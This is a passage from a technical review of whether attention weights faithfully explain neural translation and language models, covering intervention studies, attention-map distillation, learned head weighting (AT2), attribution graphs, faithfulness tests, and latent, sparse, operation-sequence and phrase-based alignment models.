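Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran a similar experiment on Transformers that continue a text. They added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, in all layers and heads. The largest constant raised the average weight on these tokens five positions back by 16–24%. Dangal and Shakya then tested whether the models used their context better.

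Dangal and Shakya found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2. The 3-billion-parameter version got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though they ran it with only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. They conclude that average attention describes what these models do but mostly doesn't control it. They suggest that function words matter through what the model has stored in their vectors. Consistent with this, inserting new commas at clause boundaries damaged predictions less than inserting random words.

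The evidence does not support a conclusion this strong. The outcome measured is a change in "degradation", which the paper elsewhere defines as the fall in attention with distance, and the description of the experiment gives no separate measure of behaviour. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the shift in weights only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. Even a clean null result would show only that extra weight on function words doesn't help, and the weight already there could still have an effect.

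Their second argument compares models on a memory task, in which a model succeeds if it ranks the right invented name above three others. When the name was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya treat this as evidence against attention, but OPT's attention also falls off more slowly with distance, so one would expect the same result if attention helped. The better evidence for their view is that both models did better at longer distances, where attention is weaker. But changing the distance also changed the spacing between the names, which might explain the improvement.

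All these models have at most 3.2 billion parameters and no instruction training. As far as the published work shows, no one has tested whether larger language models depend on their attention weights when they translate.

### What altered weights can prove

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys a vast literature from several fields whose researchers communicate too little with one another. It compares each field's insights and open problems without deciding which side of the debate is right. Some of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means, but the experiments also support different conclusions depending on whether changing the attention weights changed the output.

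If the output stays the same, the original weights were not necessary for it, but as with ablation, the model may have switched to a backup route. For example, if the decoder still outputs "noir" when the weight on "black" is moved to "The", it might now be getting information about the adjective from the encoding of "The", even though it originally used the encoding of "black".

If the output changes, the weights had some effect, but part of the change may come from giving the decoder a mixture it has never received. Setting every weight to zero is the extreme case. The resulting empty mixture cannot occur in normal use, so the loss of every content word is weak evidence that those words depend on attention. Equal weights over a long sentence are probably almost as far from normal use. Removing only the largest weight and rescaling the rest, as Serrano and Smith did, is milder, but it can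 also produce unusual mixtures.

Unfamiliar states therefore make attention look more important than it is, while backup routes make it look less important. This is why Moradi and colleagues' 21% for content words can't be turned into a percentage of words that attention explains. Some of the 79% that changed may have done so only because the mixture was unfamiliar, and some of the 21% that stayed the same may still have depended on the attention weights in the original run.

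A less disruptive test would replace the weights at one step with weights the same model produced at another step of the same sentence. The decoder would have received that mixture of encoder states before, though when its own state was different. Researchers could also measure how far each altered mixture lies from those that occur in normal translation, and discard the extreme ones. None of these studies seems to have done either.

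## How well attention weights predict a model's behaviour

Experiments that alter attention weights have not settled whether the weights explain a model's output, but the weights could still help predict what the model does. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this in two main ways. Some gave the weights to a second model to see whether it translated better. Others used them to predict how the output would change if part of the input were missing.

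### Giving a student the teacher's maps

In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) started with a trained translation model, the teacher. For each sentence pair, they computed a map with a score for every pair of source and target tokens. They then trained a new model, the student, and gave it the map along with the source sentence in both training and testing. They scored the method that made the map by the student's gain in BLEU.

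The experiment compared three methods. The attention map is the average of the teacher's cross-attention weights over all layers and heads. Value zeroing replaces one token's value vector with zeros, leaves the queries and keys unchanged, and measures how much the vector at another position changes. Saliency is the size of the gradient. Each map had a 1 for the strongest link in each row and zeros elsewhere, and the student's encoder multiplied its attention scores by the map before the softmax.

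| BLEU | No map | Saliency | Attention | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 28.79 | 30.02 | 40.00 | 39.95 |
| Spanish–Italian | 29.05 | 29.07 | 36.74 | 38.40 |
| German–English | 16.85 | 16.74 | 22.41 | 23.69 |
| English–Danish | 13.93 | 15.43 | 38.67 | 26.35 |

In 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues extended the comparison to eight methods, two teachers and four ways of combining a map with the student's attention scores. They trained each student on 220,000 sentence pairs and kept all the scores in a map instead of only the strongest. The best of the new methods was layer gradient × activation, which multiplies each entry in the encoder's final vectors by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that entry.

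Multiplying the attention scores by the map worked best. On French–English, with maps from a small teacher, Marian, this raised BLEU from 27.0 to 55.8 for attention, 54.1 for value zeroing and 42.1 for layer gradient × activation. The other five methods, all gradient-based, reached 33.5 to 40.1. With maps from a larger teacher, mBART, value zeroing ranked first every time, while the results for attention depended heavily on how the student used the map. On French–English, attention maps gave 59.7 when multiplied but only 31.8 when added. mBART puts a large weight on the last source token for almost every target word, a pattern that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in other Transformers.

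These scores measure how much a map helps the student to match a human translation. For a test closer to faithfulness, Nourbakhsh and colleagues had the teacher translate each sentence, computed the maps for that translation, and trained the student to reproduce it. BLEU then measures agreement between student and teacher. These are the results for Marian with multiplication:

| Map | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
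|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Weakest method (GradientSHAP) | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

There are two reasons to doubt that attention weights are among the best available guides to what a translation model will output, although they appear to be.

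### What the maps give away

The teacher computes each map with the target already known, and the student has the whole map before it writes its first word, so the map may give away part of the target. Using the scores only to rank the methods doesn't remove this problem, because some maps may give away more than others.

For the command "jump twice after walk", the output is WALK JUMP JUMP. A map with one peak for each output word would point to "walk", "jump" and "jump". A student with this map only has to translate the highlighted words in order, because their order and repetition already reflect "after" and "twice". A map that also marked those two words would describe the computation better, but it would probably help the student less. Maps that look like word alignments therefore score better on this test, even when they omit words that determined the output.

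The strongest evidence for a leak comes from the 2025 experiments. To find out what information the maps contain, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also built maps without any attribution method, putting a 1 wherever a source token and a target token were the same part of speech. These maps raised BLEU to 43.46 on French–English and 40.57 on Spanish–Italian, more than any attribution map did. On the other two language pairs, they helped less than attention but were still better than no map. Since the part-of-speech maps contain nothing about the teacher's computation, a large BLEU gain doesn't show that a map describes the teacher.

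The 2026 study includes two controls, random maps and nearly diagonal ones. Both lowered BLEU, on German–English from 25.8 to 23.0 and 21.6 respectively, which shows that not every pattern helps. But neither kind of map was made from the words of the translation, so the controls provide little evidence about leaks.

The maps' success in the encoder is also odd, because the encoder reads only the source. Putting the maps into the student's cross-attention, where weights linking source to target would seem to belong, lowered BLEU from 27.0 to 19.9 on French–English and from 40.7 to 26.3 on Arabic–English, even with multiplication. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student drifts from the sentence the map was made for, so the map no longer fits. They suggest that maps help in the encoder because they make information about later target words available to the whole sentence at once.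 This explanation seems plausible, and it implies that the maps leak information about the target.

The other worry is that attention-like maps may be easier for a student built on attention to use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training another Transformer to reconstruct each method's maps from the source and target. They measured how often it recovered the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token. Across the eight methods, this recovery rate correlated very strongly (between 0.88 and 0.97) with the student's BLEU. They conclude that the student benefits from maps it can imitate. If so, a method that correctly recorded a messy computation would score low because its maps were hard to imitate.

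Value zeroing measures the effect of removing a vector, yet it did about as well as attention, so methods other than attention weights can do well in the student test. But value zeroing also works inside the attention mechanism, and the ranking of methods changes with the kind of second model. In the proxy test of Li, Liu and colleagues, where another network received only the top-ranked words, gradient norms beat attention on a large Chinese–English task. The student experiments are good evidence that attention maps contain usable information about which source word goes with which target word, but much weaker evidence about what the teacher relied on.

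### Learning which heads to read

A more direct test is whether attention predicts the effect of removing part of the input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, using language models that answer a question about a given context, such as a news article. They define the influence of a part of the context as the fall in the response's probability when that part is removed. Measuring this directly takes many runs of the model for every response, so their method, AT2, predicts it from the attention weights the model computed while generating the response.

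A plain average treats all heads alike, whereas AT2 learns a coefficient for each one. The score of part $i$ of the context is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to part $i$, averaged over the words of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient.

Suppose a model with two attention heads outputs "noir". The first head gives "black" a weight of 0.7 and the end mark 0.1, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the heads ranks the end mark first, with 0.45 against 0.40 for "black". If removing "black" changes the output and removing the end mark doesn't, AT2 might learn coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, which would give "black" a score of 0.71 and the end mark 0.18.

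The fitting goes as follows:

1. The model writes responses to 2,000 training examples.
2. For each example, the researchers hide a random half or so of the context tokens by blocking all attention to them, and record the probability $p$ of a sentence from the original response. They do this 32 times.
3. For each of these trials, AT2 adds up the scores of the tokens that remained visible.
4. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients so that these sums correlate as closely as possible with $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

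All the coefficients start equal, so training begins at the plain average. The fitting takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with the plain average, with gradients, and with a linear model fitted separately to each response using 32 to 256 ablations. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell after they removed the five highest-scoring parts, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over random ablations. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarising and question answering, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, whose final answers they traced back to its written reasoning.

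AT2 beat the plain average and the gradients throughout. It did about as well as the linear models that needed many ablations for each response. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

The coefficients helped in one example, where Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and listed the lengths of a kicker's three field goals. One head in layer 19 had large weights on the three numbers, "27", "21" and "25", while two other heads had large weights on text that seemed unrelated. The plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and the linear model with 256 ablations both picked out tokens related to the answer.

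So the attention weights contain information about what matters to the output, at least in these models. This doesn't justify the usual practice of averaging them, because AT2's training could have settled on the average but found better coefficients. AT2 learned which heads to trust from the ablations. There was also no general rule for picking heads by position, since the large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of the other two models.

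A head may also predict the effect of an ablation without causing it. If one head locates a number and another copies it, the first could get a large coefficient even though its output hardly affects the answer. AT2 also misses any effects that the ablations it learns from miss, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its scores ignore interactions between tokens.

The coefficients can't fix every problem with raw weights, either. Each coefficient applies to a whole head, so AT2 can't scale down the weight on a token with a short value vector without also scaling down that head's weights on other tokens.

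### Following influence through earlier output

Most of these methods score the source or context directly and ignore the words the model has already written. If the model took the gender of "noir" from "chien", for example, they could miss the influence of "dog" altogether. Walker and Ewetz (2025) address this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* by tracing influence through the earlier output.

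Their method, CAGE, can start from any technique that scores all the earlier tokens at each step. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose this gives "black" 0.6 and "chien" 0.4 when the model writes "noir", and that "chien" itself came entirely from "dog". Scoring the source alone would leave only "black" on the list. CAGE multiplies along the path from "dog" through "chien" and credits "dog" with $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$ that comes directly from token $j$, the total over paths of every length is

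$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum has finitely many terms because a token can only depend on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five scoring methods and four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the output fell. CAGE did better than direct scoring in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by an average of 11% on two datasets that require finding information and 16% on arithmetic problems. They also mixed irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems and checked whether the credit was spread fairly evenly over the relevant ones. CAGE improved the spread in 17 of 20 comparisons.

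The CAGE experiments included attention only in combination with Integrated Gradients, multiplying the two scores. On the arithmetic problems with Llama 3 8B, CAGE reduced the area under the probability curve from 0.429 to 0.409 for this combination (lower is better). It reduced the area from 0.285 to 0.221 for a method that blanks out one sentence at a time. Part of the difference between the two methods may come from the test, which blanks out sentences in the same way as the second method.

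Multiplying shares assumes that influence passes on in fixed proportions, which needn't be true. For example, a model might write "Anna has 5 red apples", taking the number from one sentence of the problem and the colour from another. If the final answer uses only the number, CAGE still attributes part of it to the sentence about the colour. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation. The graph still improves on leaving out the earlier output. A graph built from cross-attention would need separate scores for the target prefix.

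### Comparing methods on the same amount of text

Tests of this sort can favour a method for reasons unrelated to its quality. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in an existing pair of tests that keep or remove words at random, using each word's score as the probability. A method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, so it tends to look better at preserving the output. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the sufficiency test, while attention kept 17 and got 0.052.

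They solved this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method kept the same expected share of the words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.47 to 0.33 without changing their order. They repeated the tests for shares from 5% to 95% and summarised each method by the area under its curve.

With this correction, attention was clearly better than random at picking words that are enough to preserve the output. Its average sufficiency scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were 0.493 and 0.461, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores, and it was close to the best methods. It was no better than random at picking words whose removal changes the output, averaging 0.768 and 0.507 against 0.779 and 0.499. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, attention had the best average for sufficiency and came second on removal, just behind a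 method of Huang and Chan's own that combines attention with gradients.

These results probably understate how well attention could perform, because they use only the last decoder layer, and AT2 suggests that the useful heads are often in other layers. But most of the other methods also performed weakly, beating random scores only when more than half of the words remained.

Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that keeps the attention weights from the original run and removes only the content of the chosen words, so the model cannot redirect its attention. In this version, several gradient methods beat attention on sufficiency in both smaller models. Huang and Chan infer that some words with large weights have little effect on the output, as one would expect if those words have short value vectors.

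### When the model already knows what the source says

All of these scores look for the origin of the output in the input text, but the model may also have learned the information in training and stored it in its parameters. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage in a programming manual that correctly explains a command in an old version of a software library. If the model already knows the command, removing the passage barely changes its answer, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer and a reader would want it cited.

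Trinh and colleagues compared a base model with a copy they trained further on relevant documents. They asked whether four attribution methods rank the passages in the same order for both models. The measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. On Llama 3 8B, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, and two random orderings of ten passages about 0.2.

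They also built a dataset of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from documents used in the further training and three from documents held back. They adapted the methods to determine whether an answer drew on the context or on the parameters, but could not reliably distinguish the two.

The unstable rankings that Trinh and colleagues call unfaithful are unfaithful only as an account of which passages support the answer. Further training changes the model, and the new model may rely less on the passage, in which case a faithful account of its computation should change too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish the text that influenced a statement from the text that supports it. Whichever account the rankings are meant to give, a low score is ambiguous in practice, because it can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model could answer without it.

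None of the four methods uses attention weights, so this is not direct evidence about attention. AT2 would probably have the same difficulty, because it learns to predict the effects of ablations. Raw weights have a different problem. Even when a large weight on an end token indicates that the source mattered little, it doesn't show whether the model relied on the target prefix or on something it learned in training.

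Node alignments are no better in this respect. Under the proof for Kim's grammar, only certain source words can affect a span, but the trained parameters can affect every span. They must, because the knowledge that "black" can become "noir" is in the parameters, not the sentence. This is usually harmless, because we want the parameters to encode French and are only asking which word the model was translating. It matters when the parameters also supply content. Suppose the source is a famous quotation missing its last word, and the model fills it in from its parameters. The grammar must still link the added word to some node, and that link would look like any other. Even a grammar with empty links could only show that the word matched no source word, not where it came from.

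An account that points only to the source therefore needs a second measurement, such as the probability of the same output when the model can't see the source. Trinh and colleagues use a similar condition, counting the questions the model answers correctly without any context. If "noir" had a probability of 0.9 with the English sentence and 0.1 without it, a link to "black" would be worth investigating. If the probability without the sentence were 0.85, the model could have produced "noir" without using the source, and the link could not show whether it did.

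## Models that choose explicit word or phrase alignments

Kim's grammar differs from ordinary attention in two ways. Each target symbol links to one source node instead of a weighted mixture of all source positions, and the links belong to a tree. Other models have only one of these features, or have both in a weaker form, so they can help show which feature makes an alignment faithful. Neither feature is enough by itself, and faithfulness also depends heavily on what else the model can access once it has chosen a source word or phrase.

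### Averaging vectors or averaging predictions

Soft attention, the ordinary kind, averages the source vectors and predicts the next word from the average. Latent-variable attention, often called hard attention, makes a separate prediction from each source vector and averages the predictions. Let $f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{s}_t)$ be the probabilities that the decoder computes for the next word from a source vector $\mathbf{h}$ and its own state $\mathbf{s}_t$. Then

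$$p_{\text{soft}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = f\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,\mathbf{h}_j,\; \mathbf{s}_t\Big)_{y_t}, \qquad p_{\text{latent}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, f(\mathbf{h}_j, \mathbf{s}_t)_{y_t}$$

In the second formula, $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the probability that the model aligns the next word to source word $j$. The alignment is a hidden discrete choice, and the model sums over all possible alignments.

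Suppose the source is "black dog", both words have a weight of 0.5, and the model is choosing its first French word from "noir", "chien" and "le". Before the softmax, the vector for "black" gives these words scores of 4, 0 and 3, and the vector for "dog" gives them 0, 4 and 3. If the last layer is linear, the averaged vector gives them 2, 2 and 3. The probabilities are then:

| | noir | chien | le |
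|---|---|---|---|
| From "black" alone | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| From "dog" alone | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Latent-variable attention | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Soft attention | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Soft attention gives "le" the highest probability, although neither source word alone would, so no single link could explain the choice. In the latent-variable model, the probability of each output word is exactly the sum of one share per source word. If this model outputs "chien", 98% of that word's probability came through "dog", although the weight on "dog" was only 0.5. For "le", the two source words contribute equally. The alignment therefore depends on which word the model outputs, whereas soft attention uses the same weights for every candidate.

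The two formulas agree when one source word has all the weight. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) also proves that the gap between them is small when $f$ is close to linear in the source vector.

### What the discrete choice does to translation

Deng and colleagues trained both kinds of model on a standard German–English dataset of transcribed talks, with the same architecture and number of parameters. They trained the latent-variable model in several ways, one of which maximises the exact sum over alignments. Another, which they call hard attention, maximises the average of the log-probabilities. In the "black dog" example, the true log-probability of "chien" is −1.00 but this average is −2.33, because "black" gives "chien" a very low probability. The model can avoid this penalty by committing to one source word in advance. Kim's training uses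 the same kind of bound for source trees, where it favours a parser that settles on one tree.

Their own method, variational attention, adds a helper network that reads the finished translation during training and proposes alignments. The last column below measures how spread out the alignment probabilities are (lower means more decisive):

| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
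| Soft attention | 32.77 | 7.17 | 1.24 |
| Latent, exact sum | 33.29 | 6.34 | 0.82 |
| Latent, average of logarithms | 31.40 | 7.37 | 0.05 |
| Latent, with helper network | 33.68 | 6.08 | 0.54 |

The latent-variable models translated better than soft attention when training handled the sum over possible alignments well. The model with the most decisive alignments had a lower BLEU score than soft attention, so decisiveness doesn't show that a model has learned good alignments. On a larger English–German dataset, the helper network raised BLEU from 24.10 to 24.98.

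Even these models spread an output word's probability over more than one source word. When Deng and colleagues kept only the five most probable alignments for each word, BLEU hardly changed, but perplexity was clearly worse when they kept only one. A single link therefore leaves out part of the probability, much as a single derivation does in the grammar. Reporting each source word's share of the probability would avoid this.

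They also trained a model with soft attention and tested it as a latent-variable model, again with only the most probable source words, and perplexity got only slightly worse. This gives some support to Bahdanau and colleagues' original suggestion that a weight is the probability of an alignment, at least for a model with a single layer of attention. Training with latent alignments and testing with soft attention worked badly.

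The helper network's alignments look better than the decoder's because its input includes the word being aligned. But the model does not use the helper network to translate, so the helper's alignments are only an estimate of the shares described above. The method also has no obvious extension to Transformers. Deng and colleagues count the equivalent of about 150 attention steps per word in the best translation models of 2018, and summing over every combination of choices would be infeasible.

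### A test with a known answer

Artificial data, unlike translation data, can be built so that the part of the input a model ought to use is known. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) used mosaics of five small pictures, one showing a car, a plane or a bird and the other four drawn from unrelated classes. The model had to name the class of the relevant picture without being given its position. A "focus" network weighted the pictures and a second network classified the result. The focus network scored each picture separately, so no picture's score or vector contained information about the others.

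With soft attention, the model usually gave one class a high probability but often spread its attention over several pictures. Training on the average of logarithms made the model concentrate its attention on one picture, sometimes the wrong one, and give its labels lower probabilities. Training on the exact latent-variable sum most often produced both the right picture and the right label.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy explain the difference by fixing the focus and training only the classifier. If the relevant picture has a moderately large share of the weight, a soft-attention classifier can learn to recognise it inside the blend, and its training loss still falls to zero. The loss then provides no gradient for improving the focus. A latent-variable model has to classify each picture alone, and an unrelated picture can occur with any label, so any weight on the wrong picture raises the loss.

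This is the best evidence that discreteness itself helps, because the correct answer is known and only the loss differs. But it comes from pictures that the model encodes separately, and models rarely encode sentences that way.

### Exact alignments between letters

Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018), in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, applied the exact sum to strings of characters. In Pingelapese, a Micronesian language, the verb "mejr" has the gerund "mejmejr". If each of the seven output letters aligns to one of the four input letters, there are $4^7 = 16{,}384$ possible alignments. The model can still sum over them exactly:

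$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} \prod_t \alpha_{t,a_t}\, p(y_t \mid a_t, y_{<t}, x) = \prod_t \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, p(y_t \mid a_t = j, y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $a_t$ is the input position aligned to output letter $t$. The right-hand side has only 28 terms. The rearrangement is valid because, given the letters already written, each choice doesn't depend on earlier choices. Many translation models break this condition by feeding each step's attention result into the next.

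Wu and colleagues compared the exact sum with soft attention and with training on a few sampled alignments. These are the results for their larger models, in per cent:

| Task | Soft | Latent, exact | Latent, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling to pronunciation (word errors, lower is better) | 28.6 | 28.2 | 29.7 |
| Names into another script (accuracy) | 40.5 | 41.1 | 36.9 |
| Inflecting words (accuracy) | 92.2 | 93.6 | 92.8 |

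The soft and exact models have identical parameters, so the exact model's gains come from where the attention weights enter the formula. These gains are small except on inflection, and with smaller models soft attention was slightly ahead on names. The exact method must compute a full prediction for every input position. This is practical with an alphabet of letters, but Wu and colleagues considered it impractical for translation, where the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words. In a follow-up, *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, Wu and Cotterell (2019) forced the alignments to run strictly from left to right and reached the best inflection results of the time.

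Wu and colleagues call their alignments "more interpretable" than soft attention based on one Finnish word, where the boundary around the prefix is clearer. On the larger pronunciation dataset, their alignment links also crossed in fewer words, 103 of 113,438 compared with 320 for soft attention. Pronunciation mostly follows spelling order, so fewer crossings make the alignments more plausible, but counting crossings doesn't test whether the alignments are faithful.

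### What the chosen position still contains

In a footnote, Kim describes latent-variable attention as more interpretable than soft attention because its word-level alignments are explicit, and treats this as an advantage similar to the grammar's. This is partly true of the models from Deng and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues, because their alignments depend on the output word and each source position's share of the probability is exact.

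But the share belongs to a position, and in both models a bidirectional recurrent network encodes the source before attention. As with soft attention, the gender of "noir" could still come from "dog" through the encoding of "black", or from "chien" in the target prefix.

Sparse attention shows that choosing positions more sharply may reveal little about the input words. It replaces the softmax with a function that can give weights of exactly zero, then averages the few vectors that remain. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested it on three text classification tasks. They measured how widely each encoding draws on the input, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For an LSTM on film reviews, the value was 0.71 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse. Making attention sparser also weakened the correlation between the weights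 and the measured importance of the input words.

The paper by Meister and colleagues contradicts itself on whether sparser attention spreads influence over more input words. Its text says that it does, but the negative correlations it reports would mean the reverse. The paper also cites Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparsity made their explanations more useful. The safest conclusion is that a few large weights identify a few encodings, and that linking those encodings to input words needs separate evidence.

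Restricting attention throughout the network may work better, because less information then spreads before the layer being interpreted. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares an ordinary and a sparse four-layer Transformer that add two-digit numbers. Both get the sums right, but the ordinary model's attention is scattered. In the sparse model, the first layer connects the digits to be added, and the second attends to the carry only when there is one. This pattern is easy to follow and matches how people add, but confirming that the model computes sums this way would still require an intervention. Two-digit addition is also much simpler than processing a sentence.

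### Writing the alignment into the output

A model can also output its alignments explicitly. In *An Operation Sequence Model for Explainable Neural Machine Translation*, Stahlberg, Saunders and Byrne (2018) trained a Transformer to output a sequence of operations instead of a sentence. A read head moves through the source from left to right, and a write head moves around the unfinished translation. The five operations are advancing the read head, writing a word, leaving a marker at the current position, jumping to the next marker on the left, and jumping to the next marker on the right.

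To translate "black dog", the model could write:

1. Leave a marker.
2. Write "noir".
3. Advance the read head to "dog".
4. Jump back to the marker.
5. Write "chien".
6. Advance the read head past "dog".

A simple program follows these steps and produces "chien noir". Each French word links to the source word under the read head when it is produced, so "noir" links to "black" and "chien" to "dog". As in Kim's grammar, every target word must link to exactly one source unit, and a source word can link to several target words or none.

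For training, Stahlberg and colleagues aligned the sentence pairs with GIZA++ and converted the results into operations. Writing out the alignments cost little in translation quality:

| BLEU | Ordinary output | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| Portuguese–English | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| Japanese–English | 28.1 | 28.8 |

On Japanese–English, the operation model's alignment error rate was 21.5%, compared with 63.7% for the attention weights of an LSTM model and 54.7% for an LSTM whose attention was trained on alignments. This comparison is biased toward the operation model. The reference alignments again came from GIZA++, this time run on the system's own translations, so the score measures agreement with the program that supplied the training alignments. The LSTMs also had to process translations that a different model had written.

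In this model, the stated alignment does not constrain the word that follows. This matters more than the error rate, and a low error rate would not rule it out. When the read head is at "black", the Transformer's 48 cross-attention heads can still read every source position. The model could draw on any part of the sentence to produce "noir", and the operations would still link it to "black". Stahlberg and colleagues say that they did not build the read head into the network or push the network's attention to agree with it.

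The paper reports an attention head in the fourth layer that moves to the next source word whenever the read head advances, and another that attends to the three words to the right of the read head. This suggests that the network tracks the read head's position, but an attention head can follow the read head without determining the output. A direct test, which the paper does not report, would insert an extra "advance" operation just before a word and check whether the model then translates the next source word.

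The operations are a faithful account of word order, because the program that assembles the sentence uses only them. "Chien" comes before "noir" because the model jumped back to the marker. For word choice, the operations are closer to a commentary, but they can still be useful. In one Portuguese example, the model wrote "abroad" where the reference has "body shape". The operations link "abroad" to "exterior", so an editor would know at once where to look, though a good bilingual dictionary might have suggested the same source word.

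The markers can be nested, which implies a tree. In the paper's Japanese example, "stable operation of 2000 hr was confirmed", one marker contains "stable operation" and sits inside a larger one that also contains "of". The model has discrete links and a tree, but these are not guaranteed to be faithful, because every prediction can depend on the whole source and on all previous operations.

### Phrases that a neural network translates

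The phrase-based model from Wang and colleagues reorders source phrases and translates each with a neural network. It is closer to Kim's grammar because it makes its predictions through the phrases it chooses. To translate "They were laughing it up on the bridge" into Chinese, a translator would move "on the bridge" in front of "laughing it up" and translate the idiom as a unit.

A derivation $d$ has three parts, and its probability is a product:

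$$p(d \mid x) = p(n \mid x)\; p(d_{\text{tree}} \mid x, n)\; p(d_{\text{leaf}} \mid x, d_{\text{tree}})$$

The model first draws $n$, the number of phrases. A parser then builds a binary tree that cuts the source into $n$ phrases, and at each split it either keeps the two halves in order or swaps them. This kind of grammar is called a bracketing transduction grammar. Finally, the network translates the phrases at the leaves. In the Chinese example, $n$ is 3 and one split swaps its halves.

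During training, a second parser that can see the target proposes matching phrases, and the network learns to translate phrase pairs of every size, up to whole sentences. Wang and colleagues can therefore use the trained model in two ways. In the one-segment mode, they set $n = 1$ and the network translates the sentence in a single pass. In the phrase mode, they start with translations of short source spans, combine them in both orders into longer ones, and keep the best few for each span.

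| Task | Transformer | One segment | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial language, phrases in new positions (accuracy) | 1.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Artificial language, few examples per phrase (accuracy) | 22.1 | 96.0 | 100 |
| English–Chinese, new verb phrases (BLEU) | 49.0 | 55.9 | 57.2 |
| English–Chinese, new noun phrases (BLEU) | 45.2 | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| German–English, 500 training pairs (BLEU) | 22.9 | 24.7 | 25.1 |
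| German–English, 4,978 training pairs (BLEU) | 29.7 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| English–Cherokee (BLEU) | 7.8 | 9.3 | 11.0 |

The artificial tasks turn subject–verb–object sentences into subject–object–verb order, so the correct phrases are known. With three phrases, the model recovered the correct trees, which is better evidence about its alignments than a few sensible-looking examples. The phrase mode helps less with strong pre-trained models. When training started from mBART50, a network already trained on many language pairs, the phrase mode beat ordinary fine-tuning on Mongolian and Azerbaijani but did worse on Marathi and Bengali.

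In the one-segment mode, the only link joins the whole output to the whole source. The model still gets nearly all of the artificial sentences right, because the phrases shaped what it learned during training.

In the phrase mode, the link between a target phrase and its source phrase sounds like a guarantee. In the basic definition, the network translates the words $x_{i:k}$ of the source phrase and sees nothing else. In practice, Wang and colleagues first encode the entire sentence, then give the decoder the vectors at positions $i$ to $k$:

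$$p(v \mid x, i, k) = \prod_t p(v_t \mid v_{<t}, \mathbf{h}_{i:k}), \qquad \mathbf{h}_{i:k} = \text{Encoder}(x)_{i:k}$$

Here $v$ is the target phrase. Suppose the model divides "The dog is black" into "The dog" and "is black". The decoder generates "est noir" without access to "le chien", because $v_{<t}$ contains only earlier words of the same phrase. The information that "noir" should be masculine must then come from the vectors for "is black", into which the encoder has mixed "dog". The alignment between "est noir" and "is black" therefore omits "dog", which the model needed to get the gender right. Encoding each phrase separately would restore the guarantee that "est noir" depends only on "is black", but the model would then have no information about the gender.

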